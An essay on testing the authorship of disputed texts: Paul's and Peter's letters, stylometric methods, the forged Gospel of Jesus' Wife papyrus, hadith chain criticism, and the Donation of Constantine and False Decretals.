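People who argue about the letters of Paul and Peter in the New Testament often confuse the question of whether the apostles wrote them with the question of whether anyone would have felt cheated if they had not.

Doubts about whether Paul wrote 1 Timothy go back to 1807, when the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher raised them, largely because of the letter's odd vocabulary. *Paul's Style and the Problem of the Pastoral Letters* (Pracht and McCauley, 2025) traces the debate from there. Later in the century, Heinrich Holzmann noted that 25 small connecting words typical of Paul are missing from 1 Timothy, 2 Timothy and Titus, which scholars call the Pastoral Letters. The content also differs from that of Paul's undisputed letters. The Pastorals describe a church with defined offices and show less urgency about the end of the world. They tend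 to use "faith" to mean a body of teaching, while the undisputed letters mostly use it to mean a person's trust in God. They also restrict women in ways that are hard to reconcile with the undisputed letters, in which women are active in the churches.

A different kind of evidence suggests that Peter did not write 1 and 2 Peter. The first letter is written in good Greek, whereas Acts describes Peter as unschooled. The second mentions Paul's letters as a collection that people misread along with "the other scriptures", and it is hard to see how Paul's letters could have gained that standing while Peter was alive.

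Some argue that the first readers would not have minded a false author's name, because pupils in antiquity often wrote in a master's name as a mark of respect. Their usual example, that followers of Pythagoras credited their own books to him, comes from Iamblichus, a philosopher who wrote some eight centuries after Pythagoras. Tertullian also said that what pupils publish may count as their master's, but he was explaining how the Gospels of Mark and Luke could carry the authority of Peter and Paul. Neither Gospel claims that Peter or Paul wrote it.

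Ehrman thinks readers regarded writing under a false name as lying, and the ancient episodes mostly support him. If writing as an apostle had been an accepted custom, the presbyter in Asia could have said so, but he said instead that he had done it out of love for Paul. Salvian offered many excuses but never claimed that other people did the same. But these episodes are weaker evidence because Serapion, Tertullian and Salvian lived long after the letters were written, when churches had more reason to police authorship, and both Serapion and Tertullian disliked what the false books taught. 2 Thessalonians is the best evidence because it is early and, whoever wrote it, shows the same expectation that a letter come from its named author.

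Another defence is that the apostles had help. Besides Tertius, Paul names co-senders, including Timothy, in several letters. *Computational Stylometrics and the Pauline Corpus* (Rosa 2025) cites research by Randolph Richards showing that letter-writers did not normally list people who had contributed nothing, and that Paul gives thanks in the plural only in letters he sent jointly with Timothy. The writer of 1 Peter says he wrote "through Silvanus", and defenders think Silvanus supplied the good Greek. Ehrman replies that there is hardly any evidence that ancient secretaries composed long letters of this sort for someone else, and that "through" may only mean that Silvanus carried the letter.

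A secretary could explain differences in vocabulary and grammar, but would less easily explain why a letter describes a different kind of church, unless Paul let him decide much of the content. In that case, it is unclear in what sense the letter is Paul's.

### Counting words

Scholars have hoped for decades that computers would settle the matter. The usual approach is to count very common words, which writers use without much thought. In Burrows' Delta, a standard method, the analyst takes the *n* commonest words and works out how far each text's rate for each word lies above or below the average of all the texts, measured in standard deviations (a *z*-score). The distance between texts A and B is then the average gap between their scores:

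Delta(A, B) = (1/*n*) × Σ |*z*ᵢ(A) − *z*ᵢ(B)|

A small Delta means similar habits. The best-known success in this field used a different calculation on the *Federalist Papers*, essays from 1787 and 1788 defending the proposed American constitution. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace found that Alexander Hamilton used "upon" about 3 times in a thousand words and James Madison about once in six thousand. They put the odds that Madison wrote certain disputed essays at 80 to 1 or better. But they had plenty of essays known to be by each man for comparison. Rosa regrouped the *Federalist Papers* without telling the program who wrote what. When the program counted the 100 most common words, it put three essays of known authorship in the wrong group. The errors rose to 12 when he counted pairs of words, and to 28 when he asked for five authors where there were three.

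Rosa objects to the work on Paul because nobody has a sample of writing that is known, on independent grounds, to be his. Nearly everyone starts from seven letters that scholars agree on (Romans, 1 and 2 Corinthians, Galatians, Philippians, 1 Thessalonians and Philemon). Livesey (2024), in *The Letters of Paul in their Roman Literary Context*, argues that even these are not real correspondence, a view that a few scholars also held in the late nineteenth century. Few scholars share her view, but word counts could not refute it, since a single forger could have written all seven in a consistent style.

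Rosa also grouped the 27 New Testament books together with six letters by the emperor Julian, who lived three centuries after Paul. His program put Julian's letters in the same group as all of Paul's except Ephesians and Colossians, though nobody thinks Julian wrote Romans. But the group held 26 of the 33 texts, so the program may have separated letters from Gospels, and a poor result from one set-up is weak evidence against better ones. Demanding a certified sample also seems too strict, because a researcher can ask whether whoever wrote Romans also wrote 1 Timothy without knowing that person's name. In comments published with Rosa's article, one of the journal's reviewers similarly described its target as the claim that style can provide empirical proof of authorship.

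Even that narrower question has produced conflicting answers. Savoy (2019), in *Authorship of Pauline epistles revisited*, found four groups of letters, with the three Pastorals together in one and Colossians and Ephesians in another. Pracht and McCauley measured 18 larger features of how a letter addresses its readers, and how these vary across the seven agreed letters. With few exceptions, the Pastorals did not differ from Paul by a statistically significant amount. This is weaker evidence for Paul's authorship than it may seem, because in short letters even a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, and an imitator who had studied Paul's letters could have picked up his ways of addressing people.

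Beijen and de Heide (2025), in *Authorship Verification of the Disputed Pauline Letters through Deep Learning*, trained a neural network on passages of about 100 words from Paul and from other early Christian letters. It classified about 84% of the test passages correctly, while always guessing "not Paul" would have scored roughly 55%. They then ran two versions of the network on letters it had never seen, including 1 Peter, which is not attributed to Paul, as a check. Depending on the version, the network assigned 8 or 10 of the 19 passages in 1 Peter to Paul. It assigned a similar share of Ephesians to him, 14 or 15 of 28 passages, so that result is almost no evidence about who wrote Ephesians. The results were clearer for 1 Timothy, with only 6 of 18 passages assigned to Paul, and for 2 Thessalonians, with 7 or 8 of 10. Beijen and de Heide advise caution about all of these results.

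Word counts can therefore show that two texts are unusually alike or unalike, given a list of features and a set of texts for comparison, but they cannot identify the writer by name. Savoy (2026), in *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts*, concluded that one author wrote both books and that this was Luke, but neither book names its author, so only tradition connects them with Luke. Word counts also cannot distinguish a forger from a secretary, or a good imitator from the original writer. In a 2009 experiment that Rosa cites, software usually attributed imitations to the writer being imitated. Specialists disagree about how much these methods can help. White (2025), in *Counting Paul*, argues that the authorship of Paul's letters has "no mathematical solution", while Robertson (2026), in *Statistical Approaches to Paul's Letters*, says that such work helps to resolve it.

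### The Gospel of Jesus' Wife

In September 2012 Karen King, a historian at Harvard Divinity School, presented a papyrus fragment the size of a business card to a congress in Rome. It was in Coptic, the latest form of the Egyptian language, and included the words "Jesus said to them, My wife". The school's *HDS Scholar Announces Existence of a New Early Christian Gospel from Egypt* (2012) called it the first evidence that some early Christians believed Jesus had been married. King stressed that it was not evidence that he had been.

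Other scholars suspected a forgery within days, and laboratories tested the fragment. In April 2014, the Harvard Gazette's *Papyrus fragment put to test* (2014) reported that the results suggested an ancient document from between the sixth and ninth centuries.

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radiocarbon dating | How long ago the papyrus plant died | Between 659 and 869 |
| Infrared spectroscopy | The chemistry of the papyrus and ink, for signs of later tampering | No sign that anyone had made or altered them at different times |
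| Raman spectroscopy | How the ink scatters light, which shows what it contains | Carbon, as in soot-based ancient inks |
| High-resolution imaging | Whether someone had altered individual letters | The letter that means "my" in "my wife" was untouched |

An earlier radiocarbon test at the University of Arizona gave a date centuries before Jesus, but the scientists there judged it unreliable, according to History News Network. The later date may well be right, but it applies to the plant, not the writing. King herself noted in 2012 that dealers sell blank pieces of old papyrus, which would pass such a test. Leo Depuydt, an Egyptologist at Brown University, pointed out that a forger could have written on one with lampblack, according to Harvard Magazine's *Papyrus and lampblack from the Gospel of Jesus's Wife appear ancient* (2014). These tests could have exposed a forger who used fresh papyrus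 or a modern pigment, but one who avoided both would get the same results as an ancient scribe.

The evidence against the fragment came from its wording. Francis Watson, a New Testament scholar, noticed that nearly all of it consisted of snippets from the Gospel of Thomas, a collection of Jesus's sayings that survives complete in a single Coptic manuscript. Andrew Bernhard, an independent scholar, then found the probable source, a line-by-line Coptic and English edition of Thomas that Michael Grondin had put online. The November 2002 PDF of that edition accidentally left out a one-letter marker before a noun, and the same marker is missing from the same phrase in the first line of the fragment. In *The Gospel of Jesus' Wife*, Bernhard (2015) lists four more oddities. One is a line break in the same place as in the Thomas manuscript. Another is a verb with two prefixes where Coptic allows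 one, which makes sense only if someone was following the English in Grondin's edition.

A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared correct phrase, because two people writing good Coptic will often use the same words by chance but are much less likely to make the same slip. This mistake also helped date the text, since nobody could have copied it before 2002. Renaissance scholars had used a related argument against the Donation of Constantine, a forged grant of power to the pope, which contained words too late for its supposed date.

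King did not accept this. She could point to ancient letters in which writers had dropped the same marker, and each of the other oddities had a possible innocent explanation. According to Cambridge University Press' *The Gospel of Jesus's Wife* (2022), she also found it extremely unlikely that a forger would combine "bumbling and sophistication" in this way. Bernhard answered that five such oddities were too many for a text with only seven lines of more than one word.

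Then one of his predictions came true. A magazine had quoted a few words of the English translation that the fragment's owner gave to King: "Jesus said this to them". Grondin's edition has "this" as the translation of a Coptic word that is missing from the fragment. Bernhard and his colleague Mark Goodacre concluded in 2014 that the owner's translation must depend on Grondin too. King released the translation in August 2015, and Bernhard (2015), in *The End of the Gospel of Jesus' Wife Forgery Debate*, found traces of Grondin in every line with more than one word, including the word "for", which also has no equivalent in the fragment's Coptic.

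King was still unpersuaded that November, according to Crux's *The case of the Gospel of Jesus's Wife still isn't closed* (2015). The owner's history changed her mind. He had given her papers suggesting that German scholars had seen the fragment in 1982. In June 2016 the journalist Ariel Sabar identified him in *The Atlantic* as Walter Fritz, a German living in Florida who had studied Coptic and briefly traded in antiquities. Bernhard (2017), in *Postscript*, notes that Fritz had at first denied both owning the fragment and having studied Egyptology in Berlin. King told the *Boston Globe* that the papers about the fragment's origin now appeared to be fabrications, according to Hempton (2016), *Statement from HDS Dean David N. Hempton*. She accepted that the fragment was more likely than not a modern forgery.

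Cambridge University Press's account names Fritz as the forger, but *SEO Atlantic GJW*, another online account, says that he has never admitted it. One reader of Bernhard's 2015 post worried that future forgers would learn from the case, for example, not to copy line breaks or take all their text from one source.

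## Hadith: judging a saying by its chain of transmitters

A *hadith* is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said, did or silently approved. Most Muslims treat his example as a guide second only to the Quran, so a hadith can settle how to pray or divide an inheritance. But Muhammad died in 632, and the most respected collections date from the ninth century. By then the reports had passed through several generations, partly by word of mouth. Muslim scholars usually began judging a hadith by looking at who had passed it on. Karen King relied on similar evidence when she stopped defending the authenticity of the Gospel of Jesus' Wife after the papers about its past owners began to look false.

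A hadith has two parts. The *isnad* is the chain of people who passed the report on, and the *matn* is the wording. Scholars mostly judged the report by its chain, though the wording could also count against it.

### The conditions for a sound report

The standard definition of a sound hadith comes from Ibn al-Salah, a thirteenth-century scholar in Damascus. Such a hadith has a continuous chain of upright and accurate transmitters, with no anomaly and no defect, according to the translation on the website of a mosque, Masjid DarusSalam (2020).

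A chain is continuous if each person heard the report from the one before. Ulum al-Hadith's *Lesson 11- Continuation of the conditions of Sahih* (2023) says that scholars must have proof of this. Scholars disagreed about how much proof was needed. Al-Bukhari, the most respected collector, is traditionally credited with requiring evidence that two successive transmitters had met at least once. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, whose collection ranks beside his, thought it was enough that they could have met, provided the later one did not habitually hide his sources.

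Uprightness concerns character, and accuracy concerns memory or careful notes. A transmitter needed both. An anomalous report contradicts what more reliable transmitters say. A hidden defect is a flaw in a chain that looks perfect, and scholars could find it only by comparing versions. For example, a teacher's best pupils might attribute a saying to a Companion (a Muslim who had known Muhammad), while one pupil attributed it to Muhammad himself.

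### One hadith, link by link

Al-Bukhari opened his collection with a saying about motives. In QuranX's *Sahih Bukhari / Hadith 1*, Muhammad says that "the reward of deeds depends upon the intentions", so a man who emigrated for worldly gain or to marry a woman will get credit only for that. The chain below runs from the latest person to the earliest.

| Transmitter | Death | How he got the report |
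|---|---|---|
| Al-Bukhari | 870 | Al-Humaydi "told us" |
| Al-Humaydi | 834 | Sufyan "told us" |
| Sufyan ibn Uyayna | 814 | Yahya "told us" |
| Yahya ibn Sa'id | about 760 | Muhammad ibn Ibrahim "informed me" |
| Muhammad ibn Ibrahim | about 738 | He "heard" Alqama |
| Alqama ibn Waqqas | between 685 and 705 | He heard Umar say it from the pulpit |
| Umar, the second caliph | 644 | He heard the Prophet say it |

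The dates allow each man to have met the one before. The transmitters also claim direct contact by saying "told us" and "heard". Many other chains use only "from", which leaves room for a missing name.

Hadith Unlocked's *Forty Ḥadīth of Nawawī* gives another of al-Bukhari's chains for this saying. It reaches Yahya through two different men but has the same names from Yahya back to Umar. According to Islam.wiki, perhaps a hundred people passed the saying on from Yahya, and critics rejected the chains that bypassed him as defective. So for roughly its first century, the saying depends on a single transmitter at each step. Umar supposedly said it from the pulpit, where many people must have heard him, yet the only sound chain goes through Alqama. Critics accepted the saying because they trusted every man in that chain.

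The two versions also differ slightly. The one in Hadith Unlocked includes a clause about people who emigrated for the sake of God and his Messenger, which al-Bukhari's opening version lacks. Someone evidently shortened or expanded the saying. Most critics allowed knowledgeable transmitters to paraphrase if they kept the meaning, so the chain is better evidence for the gist than for each word.

### Recording who could be trusted

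Critics needed information about thousands of people, many of them obscure, so they compiled biographical dictionaries. A typical entry lists a person's teachers and pupils, gives a date of death if the compiler knew one, and quotes earlier critics' opinions. Al-Bukhari compiled one with about 12,000 entries. A death date could expose someone who claimed to have studied with a teacher who was already dead. Critics also suspected a pupil who reported something from a famous teacher that none of the teacher's leading pupils had passed on.

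In *When God Created the Intellect*, Joshua Little, a historian of early Islam, collects critics' verdicts on one rejected hadith. In most versions, God tells the newly created Intellect to come forward and go back, then says he has created nothing better. Several chains trace this saying to Muhammad. One passes through Sayf, a nephew of the eminent scholar Sufyan al-Thawri. Ibn al-Jawzi, a twelfth-century critic, wrote that the experts agreed Sayf was a liar, and none of al-Thawri's notable pupils transmitted the saying. Another chain includes Dawud ibn al-Muhabbar, who, according to the critic Ibn Hibban, invented hadiths and attributed them to reliable people. Ibn al-Jawzi rejected a third chain because it included three men in a row about whom nobody knew anything.

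Some critics also discussed the wording. Philosophers whom the theologian Ibn Taymiyya (died 1328) considered heretics cited a version in which the Intellect is the first thing God created. Ibn Taymiyya called the report invalid and added that, on a correct reading of the grammar, it would only describe what God said when he first created the Intellect. Ibn Hajar, a fifteenth-century scholar, preferred a better-attested hadith in which God created the pen first.

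Once critics had identified a forger, they rejected any report that depended on him and recorded the charge for later readers. Ibn al-Jawzi also compiled a large book of hadiths he considered forged. Some forgers meant well. Ibn al-Salah tells of Nuh ibn Abi Maryam, who admitted inventing hadiths about the merits of each chapter of the Quran because people were neglecting it for law and history. The presbyter who forged a book out of love for Paul gave a similar excuse. The system worked best against people with bad reputations, so a respected teacher who improved a report was more likely to escape notice.

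### What al-Bukhari's totals count

Al-Bukhari reportedly said that he chose the hadiths in his collection from about 600,000. Modern editions contain roughly 7,500, so people sometimes conclude that he judged nearly 99 per cent of the material false.

The two totals don't support that conclusion. Specialists counted each chain as a separate hadith, so the saying about intentions could count a hundred times through Yahya's pupils alone. Their totals also included sayings of Companions and of the next generation, the Followers. Al-Bukhari is also said to have left out many sound reports to keep the book short. The 7,500 includes repeats, such as the saying about intentions, which appears seven times. Ibn Hajar, who wrote the best-known commentary on the collection, counted about 2,600 different hadiths. Nobody can check the figure of 600,000, which may have meant only a very large number.

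### Schacht's case against the chains

The Hungarian scholar Ignaz Goldziher argued in 1890 that many hadiths came out of disputes in the first two centuries of Islam. Wakelnig notes in *Western Science and the 'hadit-problem'* that he still accepted that the Companions had preserved some of Muhammad's words and deeds. Joseph Schacht was more sceptical. In a 1950 book on the origins of Islamic law, he argued that jurists had first cited the opinions of Followers, then attributed the same rules to Companions, and finally to Muhammad. Each step gave a rule more authority in debate. If this is right, an impressive chain can be a sign that a report is late.

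The hadith of the Intellect seems to have had its chain extended backwards. One version attributes the saying to al-Hasan al-Basri, a Follower who died in 728. In another, al-Hasan attributes it to Muhammad, and in a third he adds that several Companions had told him so. Little thinks the saying was al-Hasan's own, because early Muslims preferred reports that went back to Muhammad and so had a reason to extend the chain. Al-Bayhaqi, an eleventh-century hadith scholar, reached much the same conclusion. Classical critics therefore knew that people extended chains backwards, and the disagreement with Schacht is largely about how often these critics failed to notice it.

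Schacht also drew attention to the common link, his term for the person at whom many chains meet. According to *The common link theory in hadith*, Schacht thought this person invented both the text and the names leading back from him to Muhammad. For the saying about intentions, the suspected forger would be Yahya ibn Sa'id. Muslim critics had known about common links since the second century of Islam, but they didn't take them as proof of forgery.

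The Dutch scholar G. H. A. Juynboll developed Schacht's theory and also inferred that if the early collections from a place left out a hadith, it did not yet exist there. He applied this reasoning to a famous hadith warning that anyone who lies about Muhammad will go to hell. *Hadīth of Man Kadhaba ‘Alayya and Argumentum e Silentio* examines the dispute that followed. If Juynboll was right, the best-known warning against forging hadiths was itself a late invention. But a hadith's absence from a collection is good evidence only if the compiler would have included it had he known it, and compilers did not include everything they knew.

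### Motzki's reply

Harald Motzki, a German historian of early Islam, thought that a common link might be the first person to collect hadiths systematically and teach them to many pupils. Such a teacher would often name only one source for each report, so a single chain would connect him to earlier transmitters even though many chains passed through his pupils. In *Methods of Dating*, Motzki writes that critics of Juynboll mainly objected to Juynboll's one-sided attention to the chains.

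Motzki's *Analysing Muslim Traditions* sets out an alternative, *isnad-cum-matn* analysis, which compares chains with texts. The researcher collects every surviving version of a hadith, diagrams the chains, and checks whether versions with a shared ancestor in the diagram also share distinctive phrases. If they do, the chains probably record real transmission, at least back to that ancestor, because people who invented chains independently would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The researcher can then reconstruct roughly what the common link taught and date it to his lifetime or earlier.

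The comparison can also expose false support. In the hadith of the Intellect, two chains supposedly go back separately to the Companion Abu Umama, which would make him a common link from Muhammad's own generation. Little found that each chain's text was more like versions from other sources than like the other text attributed to Abu Umama. He concluded that the versions had at least become badly mixed, and that someone might have falsely attributed one of them to Abu Umama.

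Scholars disagree about how far back this method can reach. Görke, Motzki and Schoeler (2012), in *First Century Sources for the Life of Muhammad*, defend their view that they can trace some reports to Urwa ibn al-Zubayr, who died in the early eighth century. Their critic Stephen Shoemaker accepts that several go back to Urwa's pupil al-Zuhri, who died in 742, but thinks there are too few chains to trace them from al-Zuhri to Urwa. Urwa, a nephew of Muhammad's wife Aisha, was too young to have known Muhammad, so even the more optimistic view reaches only the generation after the eyewitnesses.

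Some researchers also question the method itself. Leube (2026), in *Conceptionalizing the Process of Transmission of Muslim Cultural Memories*, observes that it borrows its family trees from the study of manuscripts and wants researchers to reconsider its core assumptions. Little (2024), in *Reflections on the 2024 ICMA Conference and the Future of Hadith Studies*, accepts the method only when texts and chains form matching groups. He rejects some researchers' view that differences in wording are enough to show that two versions are independent, because a person who copies a report can also paraphrase it.

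### Aisha's age at marriage

Little used the method on one of the most disputed hadiths. In al-Bukhari's version, Aisha says that Muhammad married her when she was six and that she went to live with him at nine. The chain goes back through Hisham ibn Urwa and his father Urwa to Aisha. Defenders of the report point to the many other chains that support it. Little's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Hadith of ʿĀʾišah's Marital Age* (2022), collects every version he could find and compares their texts and chains.

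Little could trace the report back to Hisham, but not to Urwa or al-Zuhri, as the historian Jonathan Brown had predicted. Little concluded that Hisham, Aisha's great-nephew, put it into circulation in the Iraqi city of Kufa between 754 and 765. In his view, the chains that bypass Hisham mostly appeared when later transmitters replaced the original chain with local or family ones.

The comparison alone does not show that Hisham invented the report, since he could have heard it from his father, so Little relies on other evidence. Hisham came from Medina, but nearly everyone who passed the report on from him was Iraqi. The earliest collections from Medina, including the *Muwatta* of the jurist Malik, omit it. The scholar Yasmin Amin had pointed out both facts in 2016, and her argument persuaded Little to give up his earlier theory that the report came from Medina. Hisham also had a possible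 motive, because early Shi'is in Iraq were hostile to Aisha and the report emphasised her special position among Muhammad's wives.

The Iraqi pupils are probably the strongest evidence here, because it is hard to see why a man who had told the story for decades in Medina would have left so little trace of it there. The story's omission from the Medinan books is weaker evidence because it is an argument from silence. The motive is plausible, but a true report could have served it equally well.

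According to New Lines Magazine's *Oxford Study Sheds Light on Muhammad Underage Wife Aisha*, traditional criteria also gave reason to doubt what Hisham transmitted after he moved to Iraq. Al-Bukhari still accepted the report. Little says the early critics rejected some versions and accepted others, apparently without systematically investigating where each came from. Many Muslims are still more likely to accept the traditional view, according to New Lines Magazine's *Why Scholars of Islam Disagree About the Age of the Prophet*.

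### How much a chain can vouch for

At the conference that Little described, held online in January 2024, some scholars wanted to give priority to the classical critics' verdicts. Little objected that a critic usually calls a man "reliable" without explaining why, whereas anyone can repeat a comparison of texts. He added that such comparisons have shown well-regarded transmitters, including al-Zuhri, adding details and extending chains. But the early critics probably had access to pupils and notebooks that are no longer available, so a verdict without reasons may still rest on good evidence.

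A sound chain can show who vouched for a report but not whether the first of them told the truth, and signed metadata on a digital file has the same limit. If every link in al-Bukhari's opening hadith is genuine, Alqama heard Umar say that he had heard it from Muhammad. The evidence that Muhammad said it still depends on Umar's honesty and memory. Sunni critics did not investigate Umar's honesty, because they held as a matter of doctrine that all Companions were upright. Shi'i scholars reject that doctrine and have their own collections, which rely heavily on reports from the imams, the men Shi'is regard as Muhammad's rightful successors. The first imam was Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law, and the others were Ali's descendants.

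Shi'i critics graded chains too, but a good grade did not guarantee an accurate text. Majlisi, a leading Shi'i scholar who died in 1699, graded one version of the hadith of the Intellect as sound and another, from the same early transmitter, as weak. Little compared the wordings and found that someone had altered the version Majlisi called sound, while the weak one seemed to preserve the transmitter's text exactly.

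## Forged church law: the Donation of Constantine and the False Decretals

Nobody could have said who had passed on the two most influential forgeries in medieval church law, a question a hadith critic would have asked. The Donation of Constantine supposedly dates from the early fourth century, and the oldest letters in the False Decretals from the first, but historians know of no writer who mentioned either before the ninth. Both still became part of canon law, the Church's legal system.

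### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation takes the form of a decree by Constantine, the first Christian emperor of Rome. He recounts that Pope Sylvester I baptised him and cured his leprosy. He places the pope above all other clergy and gives Sylvester and his successors the Lateran palace, the imperial crown and robes, and rule over Rome, Italy and the western provinces. He says he will move his capital to Byzantium because an earthly emperor should have no power where God has placed the head of the Christian religion.

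Lorenzo Valla, a fifteenth-century Italian scholar, wrote the best-known attack on the Donation of Constantine. Christopher Coleman translated it as *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922). In his introduction, Coleman places the forgery in the popes' writing office, most probably under Paul I (757–767), because many of its words and phrases are typical of that office at the time. The popes were then breaking away from the emperor in Constantinople. Coleman thinks the forger wanted written authority for a transfer of power in Italy that had largely happened already.

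At least ten popes later cited the Donation. According to Valla, Pope Eugenius IV refused to crown Sigismund as Roman emperor in the 1430s until Sigismund confirmed it. Valla thought this absurd, because an emperor who accepted the Donation had no western empire left to rule.

### Building the False Decretals

A decretal is a letter in which a pope settles a question of church law. In the ninth century, forgers in northern France produced the False Decretals, which mix nearly a hundred invented decretals with genuine documents. The compiler calls himself Isidore Mercator. According to the encyclopedia article *False Decretals (Pseudoisidorian Forgeries)*, medieval readers often took him for St Isidore of Seville, a famous seventh-century scholar. Historians call the unknown forger or forgers Pseudo-Isidore.

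The Catholic Encyclopedia's *False Decretals* divides the collection into three parts. The first contains 60 letters attributed to popes from Clement, at the end of the first century, to Melchiades, who died in 314, and 58 of them are forgeries. The second contains the rulings of 54 church councils, nearly all authentic. The third contains letters attributed to 33 later popes. About 30 of these letters are forged, and the rest are authentic.

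Most of the genuine material came from the *Hispana*, a Spanish collection from about 633. Pseudo-Isidore had a corrupt French version, and *Towards a Theory of Pseudo-Isidore* (2013) describes how he corrected and slightly expanded it before combining it with his forgeries. The papal letters in the *Hispana* began with Damasus, who became pope in 366, so readers had few earlier ones for comparison. To explain where his earlier letters came from, Pseudo-Isidore forged an exchange in which the bishop of Carthage asks Damasus for his predecessors' letters and Damasus agrees to send them.

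Many of the forgeries also filled gaps that readers already knew about. The *Liber Pontificalis*, a sixth-century chronicle of the popes, mentions decrees whose texts had disappeared, if they had ever existed. Pseudo-Isidore wrote letters to match, mostly by joining phrases from older writings. Scholars have counted more than 10,000 borrowings.

The False Decretals show how much the meaning of a borrowed sentence could change. In about 446 Pope Leo I rebuked the bishop of Thessalonica, his deputy in the Balkans, and reminded him that he had received only a share of the pope's responsibility, not his full power. Pseudo-Isidore put Leo's words, largely unchanged, into a letter from a later pope, Vigilius, and applied them to all the churches, so that a remark about one deputy became a statement about the powers of every bishop.

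Anyone who checked a council ruling in the collection against another copy would usually have found that it matched, which gave them a reason to trust the letters beside it. Eusebius's test of style would not have helped, because the letters were largely made of real early Christian prose. A reader who recognised a fifth-century author's sentence in a letter by a second-century pope could easily conclude that the author had quoted the pope. Knibbs (2015), reviewing a book by the historian Clara Harder in *Harder, Pseudoisidor und das Papsttum*, reports her view that this borrowing made papal letters look like the earliest source of all the Church's main rules. The length of the forgeries must also have discouraged checking. Knibbs, in *The Forgeries of Pseudo-Isidore*, estimates that the Decretals and their companion texts together approach the length of the Bible.

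### Protection for bishops

In 833 rebels deposed the emperor Louis the Pious. After he regained power, a council at Thionville in 835 removed Ebo, archbishop of Reims, and other disloyal bishops. Bishops could expect this sort of trial whenever their side lost a civil war.

The forged letters made it almost impossible to convict a bishop. No secular court could try him, no layman could accuse him, and no cleric could accuse a superior. A conviction took 72 witnesses, a number Pseudo-Isidore adapted from an old custom that only a council of 70 or 72 bishops could condemn a bishop. If enemies had driven a bishop from his post, he could refuse to answer any charge until he had his office and property back. He could also appeal to the pope, and some of the letters allowed a local council only to hear the evidence and send the case to Rome for judgment.

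Most modern historians have thought Pseudo-Isidore cared about the pope mainly as a distant judge who could overrule kings and archbishops. Harder argues that he also wanted to increase the pope's power for its own sake. Knibbs thinks the two aims can't be separated, because the same rules served both. One rule, for example, voided a council's proceedings unless the council met by the pope's authority. This protected bishops from hostile councils, but it also transferred to Rome the right to authorize councils, which Frankish kings had exercised by custom.

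### The workshop at Corbie

In 2000 the German historian Klaus Zechiel-Eckes published evidence that the forgers had worked with books from Corbie, a monastery in northern France. Marginal notes in two manuscripts from its library matched the passages Pseudo-Isidore used. An obituary from the University of Cologne, where Zechiel-Eckes taught, says the forger was most probably Paschasius Radbertus, a monk and later abbot of Corbie who died around 859.

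Knibbs accepts the evidence about the library but doubts that it identifies Radbertus as a forger. Other people could use the monastery's books, and Radbertus was never a bishop. Most of what the forgers wanted appears nowhere in his own writings.

Scholars also disagree about the date. Zechiel-Eckes preferred the 830s and saw the Decretals as a defence of the bishops who lost their posts in 835. The older view puts them between 847 and 852. Nobody has found a manuscript or a quotation that is certainly earlier than 850. The forgers also produced a book of false royal laws with a preface written after 847, and the Decretals seem to copy many sources in the altered form found in that book. This evidence for the later date looks stronger, though the forgers could have worked on both books for years and added the preface at the end.

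### Valla's arguments

Valla wrote his treatise in 1440, while secretary to Alfonso, king of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, who was in conflict with Pope Eugenius IV over territory in Italy. Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, had made some of the same points about seven years earlier. Valla plainly had a motive to attack the Donation, but readers could check his arguments, and his treatise was the one that convinced people.

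Some of Valla's arguments were about single words. In the Donation, Constantine says that he has consulted his "satraps", a title for Persian governors. Valla could not remember reading of a satrap in Roman government, and he was right about Constantine's time. Coleman notes that Romans began using the word for their own high officials only in the mid-eighth century, which helps to date the forgery.

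Valla also found evidence of forgery in the Donation's use of titles. Constantine makes the Roman clergy "patricians", but Valla argued that in Constantine's day a man was a patrician by descent, and that the books in which rulers bestow the title all concern later times.

The clearest mistake in the Donation is that it mentions the church of Constantinople before the city was founded. Constantine, supposedly writing in Rome a few days after his baptism, gives the pope supremacy over the churches of Alexandria, Antioch, Jerusalem and Constantinople. Further on, he announces a plan to build a new city in the region of Byzantium and name it after himself.

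Valla also looked for other traces the gift should have left. He could find no governors appointed by Sylvester and no account of how the popes later lost the West. The historian Eutropius, who served under Constantine's nephew Julian, mentions no such transfer. Valla owned coins that later emperors had issued with Latin inscriptions, but knew of none issued by the early popes. These are arguments from silence, like the one Eusebius used against doubtful apostolic letters. They are much stronger than his because a change of ruler in half the Roman Empire could not have gone unnoticed, as a short letter could for decades.

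Some of Valla's other criticisms were mistaken. He worked from an abridged text in a copy of Gratian's *Decretum*, the main medieval textbook of canon law, and sometimes blamed the forger for a copyist's errors. For instance, he ridiculed the meaningless word *banna*, where better manuscripts have *banda*, an eighth-century word for flags. He also quoted a letter from Pope Melchiades as reliable evidence that Constantine had given the Church much less. Coleman calls the letter as obvious a forgery as the Donation. The False Decretals include letters in Melchiades's name, so this one may come from the same collection as the Donation.

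The Inquisition in Naples questioned Valla on suspicion of heresy in 1444 and let him go after Alfonso intervened, according to *The Power of the Text in Humanist Culture*. Four years later he was writing letters for Pope Nicholas V, and in 1455 he became a secretary to the next pope. The German humanist Ulrich von Hutten printed the treatise in 1517, and it helped turn Martin Luther against Rome. Nevertheless, in the early 1520s Raphael's assistants painted a Vatican wall with a scene of Constantine making his gift to Sylvester.

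### Blondel's exposure of the Decretals

The Decretals took longer to expose. In the fifteenth century Nicholas of Cusa and another cardinal, John of Torquemada, rejected some of the earliest letters, including those under Clement's name. A group of Lutheran historians, the Magdeburg Centuriators, attacked the collection openly in 1559. Antonio Agustín, the leading Catholic expert on canon law at the time, had serious doubts but felt he lacked proof. The official 1580 edition of canon law still treated the letters as genuine.

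David Blondel, a French Calvinist minister, supplied the proof in 1628. His *Pseudo-Isidorus et Turrianus vapulantes* (roughly, "Pseudo-Isidore and Turrianus get a beating") also attacked the Jesuit Francisco Torres, who had defended the letters. Blondel showed that the letters quoted authors who lived long after the popes who had supposedly written them. Letters attributed to popes before 314 used documents from the fourth and fifth centuries, and some of the later forgeries contain material from the early ninth.

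A single sentence shared by a papal letter and a later author proves little, because the author might have been quoting the pope. But it is hard to believe that dozens of writers in different countries, over several centuries, all quoted letters that none of them ever mentioned. The borrowed passages that had made the letters sound authentic now gave each letter an earliest possible date, much as an error in a 2002 online edition did for the Gospel of Jesus' Wife. In the eighteenth century two Catholic priests, the brothers Ballerini, identified the last few forgeries that Blondel had missed.

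### What survived

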